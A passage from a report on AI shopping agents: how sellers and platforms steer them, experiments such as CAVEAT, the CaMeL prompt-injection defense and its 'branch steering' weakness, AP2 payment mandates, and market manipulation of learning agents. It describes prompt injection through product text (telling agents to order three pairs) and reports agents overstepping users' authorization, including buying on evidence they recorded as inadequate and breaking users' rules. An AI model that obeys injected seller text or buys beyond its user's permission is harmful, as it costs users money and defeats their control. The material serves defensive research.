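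Ethayarajh and Frey measured "machine-usable information", which is roughly how much a listing's text helps predict a language model's decision about the product. It rose by 0.143 bits after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, over 40% of the largest possible increase. One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The information usable by people fell slightly, but the change could be due to chance.

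The timing suggests that sellers were responding to AI. Machine-usable information rose after ChatGPT's release and then dipped, perhaps because sellers realized that ChatGPT relied on old training data rather than their current listings. It rose again in 2024, when ChatGPT Search began to read live pages. The effects were strong for ordinary consumer goods, but there was no significant change for art, collectibles, books and music. Chicago Booth suggests that sellers held back in these categories because buyers there dislike signs of AI.

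Sellers may not have been targeting AI buyers. Some may have copied successful shops, or used a language model to guess what people would like. Others may have had ChatGPT write their listings to save time, although this alone wouldn't explain the dip.

The measure also can't distinguish inflated wording from clearer wording. A seller can write for AI readers without adding praise. For example, replacing "a cheery little bowl" with the bowl's diameter and material makes the listing more useful to a model, and probably to the user as well. In the study, words such as "cheery" and "sincere" made the models' decisions less predictable, while "junk" and "scarce" made them more predictable.

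### From these effects to manipulability

In Frankel and Kartik's model, the right weight for a signal depends on k, the spread of inflation at full weight relative to the spread of true quality. Most of the experiments instead measure how strongly an AI agent's choice responds to a signal, which corresponds to the weight, b, in their model. A price-equivalent of 21% means that the agent gives a sentence a lot of weight, whether or not sellers misuse it.

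In the rewriting test, a single request to GPT-4.1 produced a new title, so a rewrite costs almost nothing. In the Etsy study, sellers seem to have changed their text once AI systems could read it. The low cost of rewriting suggests a high k for titles, but only if some sellers gain more from it than others. None of these studies measures how much the gains would differ among sellers who were all optimizing their text.

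Estimating k directly would require products of known quality. Researchers could have an agent score the listings for fifty pairs of headphones that already have laboratory scores. They could then pay the sellers for higher agent scores, much as Björkegren and colleagues paid phone users in Nairobi, and have the agent score the listings again. Suppose the laboratory scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the sellers' inflation at full weight is unrelated to quality. If the inflation has a standard deviation of 5 points, k is 0.5 and the best weight is 0.77. If its standard deviation is 20 points, k is 2 and the best weight is 0.42.

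Without a measure of quality, we also can't tell whether an agent currently gives a seller's claim too much weight. Suppose an agent treats a best-seller claim as worth $17 on an $80 pair of headphones. If the claim is always true and best sellers are worth $17 more than other pairs, the agent is right. If half of the sellers who make the claim are lying and their headphones are average, the claim is worth $8.50. If every seller makes it, it is worth nothing. An experiment that assigns the claim at random would give the same $17 result in all three cases.

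How much the user loses depends on which product carries the claim. In the headphones example, pair A is worth $15 more to the user than pair B. If the agent otherwise judged both correctly, a $17 claim on B's page would make it buy B, and the user would lose $15. A $1.28 claim wouldn't change its choice. Even the $17 claim wouldn't sell pair C, which is worth $50 less than A, unless C's seller had also inflated the rest of its description. Robinson and colleagues come closest to measuring this kind of loss, because they knew which listings were scams, but in their experiment the misleading text came from an adviser rather than the seller.

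## Building the rule into an agent

A developer who knows which signals an agent should rely on still has to make a language model act accordingly. Training won't necessarily do this, since a badge or a reworded title can change a model's choice. A safer design puts as much of the rule as possible into ordinary code and leaves the model only the work that needs judgment, such as reading a page.

### A procedure for the headphones

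Before visiting any shop, the agent writes the user's request as a short specification. For the commuter's headphones, the hard requirements might be a total price of at most $100, free returns and a return rate below 10%. The specification also lists the qualities to maximize, here quiet on a train and comfort. If the user hasn't said which matters more, the agent can ask now, before any seller's wording influences the answer. The user confirms the specification, and the agent can't edit it while browsing.

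The developer will already have sorted the information on a typical product page by who can change it.

| Field | Who can change it | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Total price at checkout | The seller, who has to honor it | Uses it in full |
| Free-return guarantee | The seller, who has to honor it | Uses it in full |
| Return rate | The seller, with difficulty | Uses it in full |
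| Laboratory noise measurement | The seller can omit it but not alter it | Confirms it with the laboratory, and lowers its estimate if it is missing |
| Star rating | The seller, at some cost | Discounts it |
| Number of sales or reviews | The seller, without an upper limit | Caps it |
| "Unbelievably comfortable" | The seller, for free | Deletes it |
| Position, badges, low-stock notices | The platform or the seller | Deletes them before comparing products |

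One part of the program reads the pages and fills in a form with the permitted fields. The part that compares products receives only the form. If the noise field accepts only a number from 0 to 45 decibels, a seller can put a false number in it but not a slogan. This also helps an agent that works through the store's own pages, because separate parts can find the checkout button and choose the product.

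Suppose the marketplace shows pair C first, in a sponsored slot. The agent notes how many headphones the site lists, filters them by the hard requirements, and then accepts or rejects each remaining listing. If the list is very long, it may have to stop when further searching is no longer likely to be worth the effort. The agent rejects pair C because of its 15% return rate, regardless of its description, which leaves A and B.

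The agent then checks only facts that could change its choice. Suppose it expects a gain of $25 from B. A's maker reports a noise measurement that, if true, would make A worth $120, a gain of $40 over its price. The agent thinks the report is 60% likely to be true, and that A is worth $90 if it is false, a gain of $10. Buying A on its maker's word would bring an average gain of 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = $28. Checking the measurement first, at a cost of $2, then buying A if it is true and B if it is false, would bring an average of 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 25 − 2 = $32.

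Before paying, the agent checks the total price again. A $16 fee added at checkout would still leave A within the $100 limit, but it would reduce A's gain to $24, making B the better purchase. The agent then buys if the user has authorized purchases of this kind. Otherwise, it asks for approval and shows the user the completed form instead of the sellers' pages, so that the adjectives it deleted don't influence the user's decision.

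### How much a platform can steer an agent

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, though apparently not all of it together. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on searching and checking. They built nine simulated marketplaces, modeled on real platforms for general retail, lodging, food delivery, resale and other goods and services. Each of 52 tasks gave an agent a request with hard requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, and preferences, such as the lowest price. Exactly one of about 70 products both met every requirement and was the best on every preference, making it the correct purchase.

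Each task had two versions with identical products and prices. In the control version, the marketplace presented the products neutrally. In the other, it used eight kinds of commercial steering at once to promote six products chosen at random from the wrong answers. Li and colleagues used no false claims, and the agent could find every relevant fact before it paid.

Five models from different developers bought the best product in 78.6% of control runs but only 17.3% of steered runs. They bought one of the six promoted products in 1.3% of control runs and 62.8% of steered runs. The wrong purchases were much worse than the best product, averaging about 0.11 on a scale where the best product scores 1. The strongest of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, bought the best product in 91.0% of control runs and 53.8% of steered runs.

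Li and colleagues also tested each kind of steering alone, with the same model on 20 retail tasks. Each row of the table covers 60 runs.

| Steering | What the marketplace does | Best product bought |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% |
| Sponsored placement | Puts paid listings near the top | 63% |
| Preferential ranking | Lists its favored products first by default | 75% |
| Drip pricing | Shows part of the price only later | 83% |
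| Defaults and bundling | Preselects extras or upgrades | 90% |
| Promotional framing | Adds discount badges and reference prices | 93% |
| Friction | Adds steps to some choices | 95% |
| Trust signals | Adds badges and displays reviews prominently | 97% |
| Scarcity and popularity | Adds low-stock and high-demand notices | 98% |
| All eight | – | 52% |

The drops from the eight tactics used separately add up to 105 percentage points, but using all eight together caused a drop of only 48, so they mostly exploit the same weaknesses. Badges and scarcity notices had little effect here, although badges had large effects in the mock shop described earlier. One likely reason is that the user's criteria always pointed to a single best product, which left less room for a badge to affect the choice. The smallest drop in the table is a single run out of 60, which could easily be chance.

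More reasoning helped a lot on these tasks. With all eight kinds of steering, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium, but did no better at high.

High effort wasn't enough when there was more to search. A harder set of five tasks had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort bought the best product in 90.0% of control runs, but in none of the 50 runs with steering. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought a worse product that met the requirements.

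### Where the decisions went wrong

Li and colleagues reviewed 200 runs, identified three recurring failures and tested each with a separate experiment.

Agents often stopped searching too early, after comparing a few products the marketplace had shown them. In one test, researchers moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 runs and never bought it. Afterward, they opened it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. The slot therefore changed how agents judged the product as well as whether they looked at it.

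Agents also prioritized some preferences over others when the user hadn't. When a request listed two equally important qualities, such as low weight and long battery life, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to favor whichever came first. Of the products it had inspected, it bought the one that was best on the first quality in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the order reversed. The user, not a seller, chose the word order, but if something this minor can decide a trade-off, a seller's choice of what to emphasize might too.

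The third failure was buying before the important facts were settled. With drip pricing alone, GPT-5.6 Terra bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs. Each time it was the product whose full price appeared late.

### Advice compared with structure

To address these failures, Li and colleagues built a harness, which is software that runs around a model and controls how it works. The harness has the model write a task specification before browsing, and the specification then stays fixed. It also gives the model a verification tool to use before buying. The tool prompts the model for evidence from the site, such as the total number of results, that it has covered all the options. It also checks whether a missing or conflicting fact could still change the choice.

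In another condition, the model received much the same advice in its instructions, but without the specification or the tool. The instructions told it to keep to the user's stated priorities, disregard promotion, inspect every available option when the number was finite, and recheck the product before buying. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort on the hard set, with steering.

| Version of the agent | Best product bought |
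|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0% |
| Advice in the instructions | 13.3% |
| Task specification alone | 6.7% |
| Verification tool alone | 66.7% |
| Specification and tool | 80.0% |

These percentages come from three runs on each of five tasks, so the difference between 66.7% and 80.0% is only two runs. The difference between advice and the full harness is ten runs out of 15, which is much harder to explain by chance. Extra steps don't explain this difference either. On the 20 retail tasks, the version with advice took 1.9 times as many steps as the ordinary agent and the harness took 2.3 times as many, but advice raised GPT-5.6 Terra's success from 11.7% to 30.0%, while the harness raised it to 66.7%.

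A model told to search thoroughly still decides when it has searched enough, and it had been getting that decision wrong. The tool instead checks a condition, such as whether the model has accounted for all 2,112 products. Li and colleagues left the tool optional, but a developer could have the payment code refuse any purchase the tool hasn't approved. The model still has to be able to carry out the search. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model, reached only 4.2% with the harness on a set of retail tasks, and 22.9% after training on the procedure.

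Real choices will be harder to verify. The tool approves a product only if it is the best on every preference, and Li and colleagues made sure that such a product always existed. If pair A is quieter, pair B is more comfortable, and no pair is best on both, the agent has to apply the user's priorities or ask the user.

The experiment also doesn't test removing seller text, because every version of the agent could see the same labels, badges and descriptions. The facts in them were true. A search found no experiment that directly compares deleting sellers' text with telling a model to be skeptical of it. *SCI-Defense* (2026) describes an intermediate approach, in which a separate model scores product text for persuasive techniques, such as stacked endorsements or urgency, and is told not to penalize plain factual statements. A shopping agent could then discount text with a high score, but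 sellers could rewrite their text until it scored low.

A direct test would need a market where some sellers make false claims and the researchers know every product's true quality. *Toolflation* (2026) has such a market, in which AI sellers describe software tools to AI buyers and the researchers run the tools to measure what they can do. The researchers could give one group of buyers the full descriptions, a second group the same descriptions with a warning to distrust them, and a third only a form with the checkable fields. Comparing the groups' results would show whether deleting the rest of the description helps buyers more than losing that information hurts them.

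### Separating instructions from evidence

Some security designs already restrict what a seller's text can do. They are meant to stop prompt injection, in which a model treats text on a page as an instruction. For example, a seller might use a product description to tell shopping agents to order three pairs. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes one such design, CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025.

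CaMeL uses two models. A planning model receives the user's request but no outside content, and writes a program for the task. For the headphones, the program might open each listing, record the price and noise measurement, drop any pair that fails the specification and buy the best of the rest. A second model reads the listings and returns the values the program needs, but it can't use tools such as the checkout. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can block an action that breaks a security rule.

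CaMeL doesn't take instructions from seller text, but it still uses that text as evidence. A seller who writes "order three pairs" in a description can't add an order to the program, because the planning model never reads the description. The seller can still win the sale by falsely claiming 35 decibels of noise reduction, because the program retrieves that number and uses it. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give such evidence.

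*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls the remaining weakness "branch steering". A plan has to allow for different situations, so what the page shows can determine which part of the plan the agent follows. The paper found that an advertisement disguised as a routine part of a web page could still send the agent to another site. Additional defenses, which compared different views of the page or asked a second model, didn't reliably prevent this.

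The separation also makes agents less useful, because the planning model can't adjust to what the pages contain. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in systems where one agent delegates work to others. With CaMeL in every agent, success on a set of professional tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by an average of 13.4 points.

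On a separate security benchmark, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. In the attacks that still worked, one agent had copied outside text into its instructions to another. A shopping agent could make the same mistake by pasting a seller's product title into a message to a checkout agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues then sent outside text through a separate channel that the second agent's planning model can't read. No attack succeeded after that, but the agents' success rate on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

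GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark even without CaMeL, so CaMeL had no measurable benefit for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks may have been too weak, because adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model in large-scale tests.

Protection reduces task completion more for agents that work through a screen, as most shopping agents do when they use a store's own pages, because the plan has to cover every pop-up and failed click in advance. Foerster and colleagues tested their version on 109 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. With protection, it completed 28% of them at the first attempt, and 57% in at least one of five attempts. The lower figure is the better guide for shopping, because an agent with five attempts would have to know which one was right before it paid. Stronger planning models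 should do better. A commerce protocol should also help, because it supplies the price and other details as separate fields, so the plan doesn't have to include steps for finding them on a changing screen.

### Purchase mandates as acceptance rules

Payment software can also enforce limits on what the agent buys. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for proving what a user has authorized an agent to buy. The proof consists of "mandates", digitally signed records that nobody can change without detection. A checkout mandate covers the order, and a payment mandate covers the payment.

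In the simpler mode of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user approves the final order. In the autonomous mode, the user signs limits in advance that work as an acceptance rule, and the agent shops within them. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* lists the available limits, which include permitted shops and items, a budget, a range of amounts and a range of dates.

In AP2's *Flow Examples*, the agent drafts the limits, and the user signs them on a trusted screen and leaves. The agent later fills a cart, and the shop signs the final order. The agent then presents the user's limits with its own signed approval of the order. The shop checks the order against the limits on items and shops, and the payment provider checks the payment against the limits on spending. If a limit can't be resolved, either can bring the user back to approve the purchase.

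AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to carry out these checks, even if the shop or payment provider uses a language model for other work. The trusted screen can't rely on a language model either. A seller's wording therefore doesn't affect whether an order passes. It could affect the limits if the agent read product pages before drafting them, which is another reason to settle the specification first.

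The order of the steps also makes it harder for a seller to raise its price to the user's limit. In AP2's autonomous mode, the seller commits to an order before the agent presents the mandates. The budget is in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies. These include the seller's own payment processor, so the seller might still learn something useful for later sales.

These limits are cruder than a threshold on the user's gain. A $100 budget allows all three pairs of headphones, including C. The mandate prevents a $900 mistake but not a $10 one. It could permit only A and B, but someone would first have to find out that C was a bad choice.

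Google released version 0.2 of AP2 on April 28, 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says that this version added autonomous payments and that Google was giving the protocol to FIDO, an industry association that sets authentication standards. FIDO is developing its own specifications from AP2 and a contribution from Mastercard, in a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, but it doesn't appear to have published a finished one yet.

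Shops don't have to use AP2. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a wider standard for agent shopping, AP2 is an optional extension that works only if the shop and the platform both support it, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has released its own draft framework that would give companies involved in a card payment access to what the consumer authorized. No single standard is likely to win, according to PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026). For now, a developer should also enforce the user's limits in the agent's own code, since many shops won't check them.

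### When to buy without asking

A user may want to review an order before the agent places it, even if the order satisfies every limit. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) studied when people want this in *Preference Is Not Permission*. They wrote 270 cases about clothing and hotel bookings, based on real customers' purchase and review histories. The cases varied in how well the product suited the customer, whether the evidence settled the customer's main concern, whether returns were possible, how the price compared with the customer's limit, and whether stock was running out. Fifteen people took the customer's role and decided whether the agent should buy automatically, confirm first or not buy.

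Even when everything was favorable, people withheld permission for an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 answers, and in most of those 37 they asked the agent to confirm first. People allowed automatic purchases in 50% of answers for hotels and 25% for clothing.

The sixteen models that Shimizu and colleagues tested were much more willing to buy. They went ahead in 89% of cases when told that a product was a poor match for the customer's taste, but in only 0.4% when the price was 20% above the customer's stated limit. Models seem to obey an explicit limit far more reliably than they infer one, which supports writing limits down before browsing.

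The models also bought when the evidence was missing or contradictory, especially under instructions that gave them more freedom. In 60% of these purchases, the model had itself recorded that the evidence was inadequate. Under the most permissive instructions, a low-stock notice raised the rate of purchases on weak evidence by 12 percentage points, whereas it made people more cautious. Such a notice shouldn't affect which product the agent picks or whether it asks the user.

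A separate check worked better than the agent's own judgment. Shimizu and colleagues had a second, cheaper model read only the product information and the customer's concern, and require confirmation if the information didn't settle the concern. This check caught every purchase based on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instructions, it asked for confirmation about a quarter as often as an agent that always asks. But the researchers wrote the cases so that the evidence was clearly present or absent, and didn't test the check on real shops. The check also tests only whether the information answers the concern, so a confidently stated false claim could pass.

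No single rule will suit everyone, because the fifteen people often disagreed about the same case. But a simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of a person's answers predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in other cases, with a median accuracy of 79%. This model generally did better than choosing the best of 80 combinations of AI model and instructions for each person. An agent could collect these answers by asking every time at first, but it would have to start again for each kind of purchase. For one person whose answers the researchers studied in detail, a model trained on clothing was little better than guessing for hotels, as was a model trained on hotels for clothing.

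Shimizu and colleagues then turned each person's answers into written rules, such as "confirm first when non-returnable", and added them to the models' instructions. Without the rules, the models bought in 39% to 87% of the cases where the person hadn't allowed an automatic purchase. With them, the range fell to 11% to 48%, so even the best model still sometimes broke the person's rules. Code could enforce the rule about returns without relying on the model if the shop states its return terms in a field the code can read. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limits, so a mandate could include this one.

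## How sellers respond once agents follow a rule

Once an agent follows a rule, sellers can look for whatever the rule rewards or leaves out. Sellers of computer parts faced a very simple rule more than 25 years ago, when a website began to rank them by price.

### A site that ranked on price

Pricewatch listed dozens of small retailers from cheapest to most expensive. Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, recorded its lists for computer memory hourly for a year from May 2000 and matched them with sales data from a firm that ran two of the shops. Each shop sold low-, medium- and high-quality versions of each memory module, but only the price of the cheapest version determined the shop's place on the list.

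At first Pricewatch ranked by the item price alone, so some retailers listed a module at $1 and charged $40 for shipping. Pricewatch then required every shop to offer basic shipping for $11 or less. One retailer gave orders with basic shipping lower priority and warned that they might take two weeks to arrive. Pricewatch later ranked by price including basic shipping, which seemed to work, but the ranking still left out the price of faster delivery. One shop charged $31 extra for two-day delivery that cost it about $6 more.

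Retailers also cut quality, which the list did not reflect. Some sold their advertised modules without a warranty and kept 20% of the price if the buyer returned one. The cheapest processors came without a fan, although an inexperienced buyer who tried to attach one could ruin a $200 chip.

Better memory modules sometimes cost a retailer only $1 or $2 more, but that was enough to change its position on this list. The prices of the 12 cheapest offers spanned less than $7 on average, or about 60 cents per place. A retailer that saved $1.20 by supplying a worse module could cut its price by that much and move from fourth to second. Ellison and Ellison estimate that the higher position alone would nearly double its sales of that module.

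| Version of one memory module | Fall in sales when the shop drops from 1st to 7th | Average markup |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality (sets the rank) | 83% | −0.7% |
| Medium quality | 66% | 17.3% |
| High quality | 51% | 27.3% |

A 1% rise in the price of the low-quality module reduced its sales by about 25%. The shops sold it at a slight loss because it attracted customers who might pay for a better one. The markup averaged about 12% across all versions and categories, though demand this sensitive to price would normally allow only 3% to 6%. A retailer couldn't easily avoid this tactic, because a decent module at a fair price would have appeared below dozens of cheaper offers.

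Sellers shift effort and money toward whatever a rule counts and away from everything else. If shopping agents rely on return rates, a headphone maker might use cushions that wear out just after the return period ends. It could also withdraw a model with a bad record and sell it again under a new number. The agent's developer can add a field for durability or for the age of the model, as Pricewatch added one for shipping, but only after discovering the problem. Asking some users a year after a purchase whether they are still happy with it would help the developer notice.

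### More accurate choices, worse offers

Sellers can also adapt to an agent's mistakes. Ning simulated two subscription sellers whose contracts combined monthly charges, usage fees, credits and setup costs. Each seller chose one of three price levels and one of three ways to present its terms: stating them directly, reordering them, or quoting quantities that the buyer had to convert. The presentation never changed what the customer would pay. Ning tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the buyer in all 81 combinations of the sellers' choices across 48 scenarios.

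In one version, the model wrote a formula for the total cost of each contract, and ordinary code calculated the totals and picked the better offer. In another, the model received the correct totals with the contracts but chose the offer itself. Amounts of money in the table are in the simulation's own units.

| | Calculator | Verified totals |
|---|---|---|
| Best option chosen, all combinations counted equally | 84.00% | 68.57% |
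| Average loss from wrong choices | 8.22 | 13.23 |
| User's average gain, all combinations counted equally | 31.43 | 26.47 |
| User's average gain in the worst equilibrium | 32.92 | 53.06 |

The first three rows treat every combination of prices and wordings as equally common. For the last row, Ning calculated each seller's profit under all 81 combinations and looked for correlated equilibria. A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of choices, possibly random and coordinated, in which neither seller can gain by departing from its part. Ning reported the equilibrium that was worst for the user.

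The ranking reversed because the calculator's remaining errors made it profitable to charge more. When the rival charged the middle price and reordered its terms, a seller that also charged the middle price earned 28.23 on average if it reordered its terms and 17.73 if it stated them directly. Cutting its price to the lowest level while still reordering its terms would have lowered its profit to 20.40. When the buyer had verified totals, the same price cut with direct wording raised profit from 31.87 to 34.20. The sellers therefore settled on the middle price for the calculator and the lowest price for verified totals.

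In one scenario, the true totals were 166.80 and 288, but the model left terms out of its formulas, so the code calculated 129 and 162. The model then chose a contract that gained the user 60, although the other would have gained 121.20.

The advantage of verified totals is much less certain than the difference in accuracy. Ning repeatedly drew 48 scenarios at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the equilibria each time. The middle 95% of the estimates ran from −13.32 to 33.77. Each draw changes the estimated profits a little, and a small change can make a different price or wording the most profitable one. The sellers then move to a different equilibrium, and the user's gain can change sharply.

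A second test held the sellers' behavior fixed and gave a clearer result. Ning found the equilibria in 32 scenarios and applied them to the other 16, where verified totals did better by 25.51, with a 95% interval of 10.69 to 42.08. But the sellers' behavior was no longer an equilibrium in the new scenarios, so real sellers would have had a reason to change it. The simulation also supplied the totals for free and without errors. Its results are a good reason not to judge an agent by accuracy alone, but only weak evidence that verified totals are generally better than a calculator.

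More reasoning didn't solve the problem. On 12 of the scenarios, Ning let the model reason at length without a calculator or verified totals. It chose the best option 87% of the time, up from 61% with verified totals. But in the worst equilibrium, the user lost 4.25 on average, whereas with verified totals the user gained 32.92.

### Agents that learn from experience

An agent could learn from its purchases how far to trust each signal, rather than follow a fixed rule. Researchers often judge such learners by their "regret", which is how much more they would have earned by sticking with the option that turned out best. A no-regret learner's average regret shrinks towards zero over time. Many standard methods achieve this by keeping a running total of each option's earnings and nearly always picking the option with the highest total.

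*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) showed that a seller can exploit these methods by being generous early on. In one example, converted here to dollars, a buyer can buy an item in each of 1,200 rounds. The item is worth $25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, $50 in a quarter and $100 in the other quarter. The buyer keeps a separate total for each value. With a fixed price, the seller could earn at most $25 per round on average, or $30,000 in total.

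Instead, the seller gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges $100:

- When the item is worth $100, the buyer always takes it.
- When it is worth $50, the buyer gains $50 each time in the first half and loses $50 each time in the second. Its total stays positive until the very end, so it keeps buying.
- When it is worth $25, the buyer gains $25 each time and then loses $75, so it stops after round 800.

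The seller earns $100 in every round from 601 to 800, and in half of the rounds after that, for a total of about $40,000. With a more complex scheme, the seller can take nearly the full $60,000 that the items are worth to the buyer.

The buyer in this model chooses its bid before it learns the price. A shopping agent that checks the total at checkout would refuse to pay $100 for something worth $25. Refusing to bid more than the item is worth protects the buyer only partly, because a scheme with falling prices still earns the seller $35,000 in this example.

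Quality is a bigger problem than price, because the agent often discovers it only after buying. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, analyze a sender that can change what its signals mean while the receiver is learning from them. To illustrate their argument, suppose a marketplace lists other companies' headphones and earns money only from a $10 protection plan, which pays $20 if a pair is bad. Half the pairs are good. The marketplace knows which ones and labels each pair green or grey.

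| | Good pair | Bad pair |
|---|---|---|
| User's gain without the plan | $20 | −$11 |
| User's gain with the plan | $10 | −$1 |
| User's gain from not buying | $0 | $0 |
| Marketplace's profit on a plan | $10 | −$10 |

If the labels always mean the same thing, the marketplace can't profit from the plan. An agent that understands the labels buys the plan only when a pair is at least as likely to be bad as good.

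Suppose the marketplace labels good pairs green and bad pairs grey for the first 200 listings, then swaps the colors for the next 200. After each listing, the agent learns what each option would have earned, and it keeps totals for each color. In the first half, it learns to buy green pairs without the plan and to skip grey ones.

In the second half the grey pairs are good. After about ten of them, the total for buying grey pairs with the plan is positive. Buying them without the plan has a worse record and doesn't catch up until the hundredth pair. The agent therefore buys about 90 plans that never pay out, and the marketplace earns $900. The green pairs are now bad, but their earlier record is so good that the agent keeps buying them without the plan, so the marketplace has no claims to pay.

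The user gains $1,800 in all, compared with $4,000 if the labels had kept their meaning. The agent still has no regret by the usual measure, because no rule that always made the same choice for a given color would have earned more than $1,800. An agent retrained on all its past purchases could have the same weakness if old purchases count as much as new ones.

A stricter kind of learner, called "no-swap-regret", limits the damage. It also checks whether it would have done better by replacing one of its choices with another every time it made that choice. In the example, the check would show that buying without the plan would have earned the user $10 more on each of the 90 pairs bought with it. Lin and Chen proved that, in the long run, a seller can do hardly any better against such a learner than with its best fixed strategy, even if the seller knows the learning method and keeps changing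 its signals.

The proof assumes that the learner has no private information, but a shopping agent usually knows something about its user that the seller doesn't. For a buyer with private values, Braverman and colleagues have a separate remedy, an improved learner that also compares its results with what it would have earned by acting as if the item were worth less. In the 1,200-round example, a buyer with a value of $50 would see that it should have stopped at round 800, as it did when the item was worth $25. The seller then earns almost no more than it would with the best fixed price.

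Even when an agent learns well, the seller can still get nearly as much as its best fixed strategy would bring. In the earlier example, where the seller designs the test, that strategy left the user with no gain on average. The agent can change this by committing to a stricter standard, but not by learning what the test results mean.

### When knowing less lowers the price

A seller can also change its price in response to what an agent knows. Suppose only one shop sells a pair of headphones, which cost it nothing to supply and are equally likely to be worth $100 or $28 to the user. If the agent can find out which value is right, the shop does best to charge $100 and sell half the time. If the agent can't find out anything, the shop charges the average value of $64. The user gains nothing in either case.

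Now suppose the agent relies on a test that identifies 80% of the $100 cases and never gives a false positive. The agent is then sure of a $100 value 40% of the time, and otherwise expects a value of $40. The shop can charge $100 and sell 40% of the time, or charge $40 and always sell. Either way, it brings in $40 on average. If it charges $40, the user gains $24 on average. With a slightly weaker test, the shop would earn more by charging the lower price.

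Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-optimal learning and monopoly pricing*, worked out the best information for a buyer in this position. With that information, a sale happens whenever one is worthwhile, and demand is "unit-elastic" over a range of prices, meaning that a higher price loses just enough sales to leave revenue unchanged. The seller then has no reason to charge more than the lowest price in that range. In the example, a more finely graded signal of this kind would lower the price to about $28 and raise the user's average gain to about $36.

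An agent can therefore benefit from ignoring some evidence even when the evidence is honest. The benefit depends on the seller knowing how little the agent has learned. In *Learning Before Trading*, Ravid, Roesler and Szentes (2021) studied a buyer who learns in private and found that as the cost of learning falls towards zero, the outcome approaches the worst of those possible when learning is free. To get the lower price, a developer would have to limit what the agent learns in a way that sellers could observe. This would rarely be worthwhile when several shops sell the same headphones, since the agent can get a lower price by comparing shops.

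### What an agent's questions give away

Sellers can also learn about the user from what the agent says. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had AI buyers discuss wireless headphones with an AI seller for up to four turns. Some buyers received no budget, only a description of the user, such as a consultant who travels often and wants strong noise cancellation. Others received only a maximum budget and instructions to keep it secret. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the most the user would pay.

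The researchers set this amount at six levels from $50 to $500 and ran 60 conversations at each level for each type of instruction. When the buyer had a description, a $100 increase in the intended amount raised the estimate by about $100. When it had a secret budget, the same increase raised the estimate by only $21. The average error was $48 with descriptions and $92 with budgets.

Removing occupations, possessions and other personal details from the conversations made little difference, and a $100 increase still raised the estimate by $93. The agent's questions revealed the amount. An agent shopping for a frequent traveler asks about different features, and reacts differently to a $40 price difference, than one shopping for a student. Alavi and Nozari call this "role coherence" and argue that telling the agent to be discreet can't prevent it, because the agent is only shopping as the described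 person would.

In the headphones example, a shop that could infer what pair A is worth to this user might charge $119 instead of $80, reducing the user's gain from $40 to $1. In the experiment, the seller never set a price based on the estimate. The researchers also chose what each invented user would pay, so the results may overstate how accurately a seller could estimate what a real person would pay.

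Alavi and Nozari suggest three defenses: an intermediary that hides who is asking, rotating between several profiles, and pooling requests from many users. All three make the service less personal. An agent could also avoid the conversation by collecting the same fields from every shop and comparing them privately.

### When the platform adapts as well

A platform and its sellers can exploit the same weakness in an AI shopping agent without any agreement. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform, six sellers and a shopping agent. The platform chose how much sellers' payments counted in its ranking and which products got badges. The sellers chose how much to pay and how aggressively to write their descriptions. Over 20,000 rounds, the platform and each seller learned by trial and error which choices earned them the most.

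The agent was a formula instead of a language model. It weighed quality against price but also favored products that were listed near the top, had badges or had persuasive descriptions. Affonso set the strength of these biases based on earlier experiments with language models.

| Who adapts | Change in consumers' gain, compared with a fair market |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
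| Both | −37.1% |

If the two effects had only added up, consumers would have lost 17.4%. They lost more than twice that because persuasive wording works better in a prominent position, and the platform was selling those positions. The worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% when the ranking was based on quality to 18.6% when payments influenced it.

Consumers gained when only the sellers adapted, because better sellers had higher profit margins and could spend more on their descriptions. That might not hold in a real market, where the worst sellers may inflate their descriptions the most. Affonso also tested fixed ranking rules and found that sellers' adaptation helped consumers even when payments made up two-thirds of the ranking, and hurt them only when payments decided it entirely. The exact share at which adaptation starts to hurt consumers probably depends on the assumptions about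 margins.

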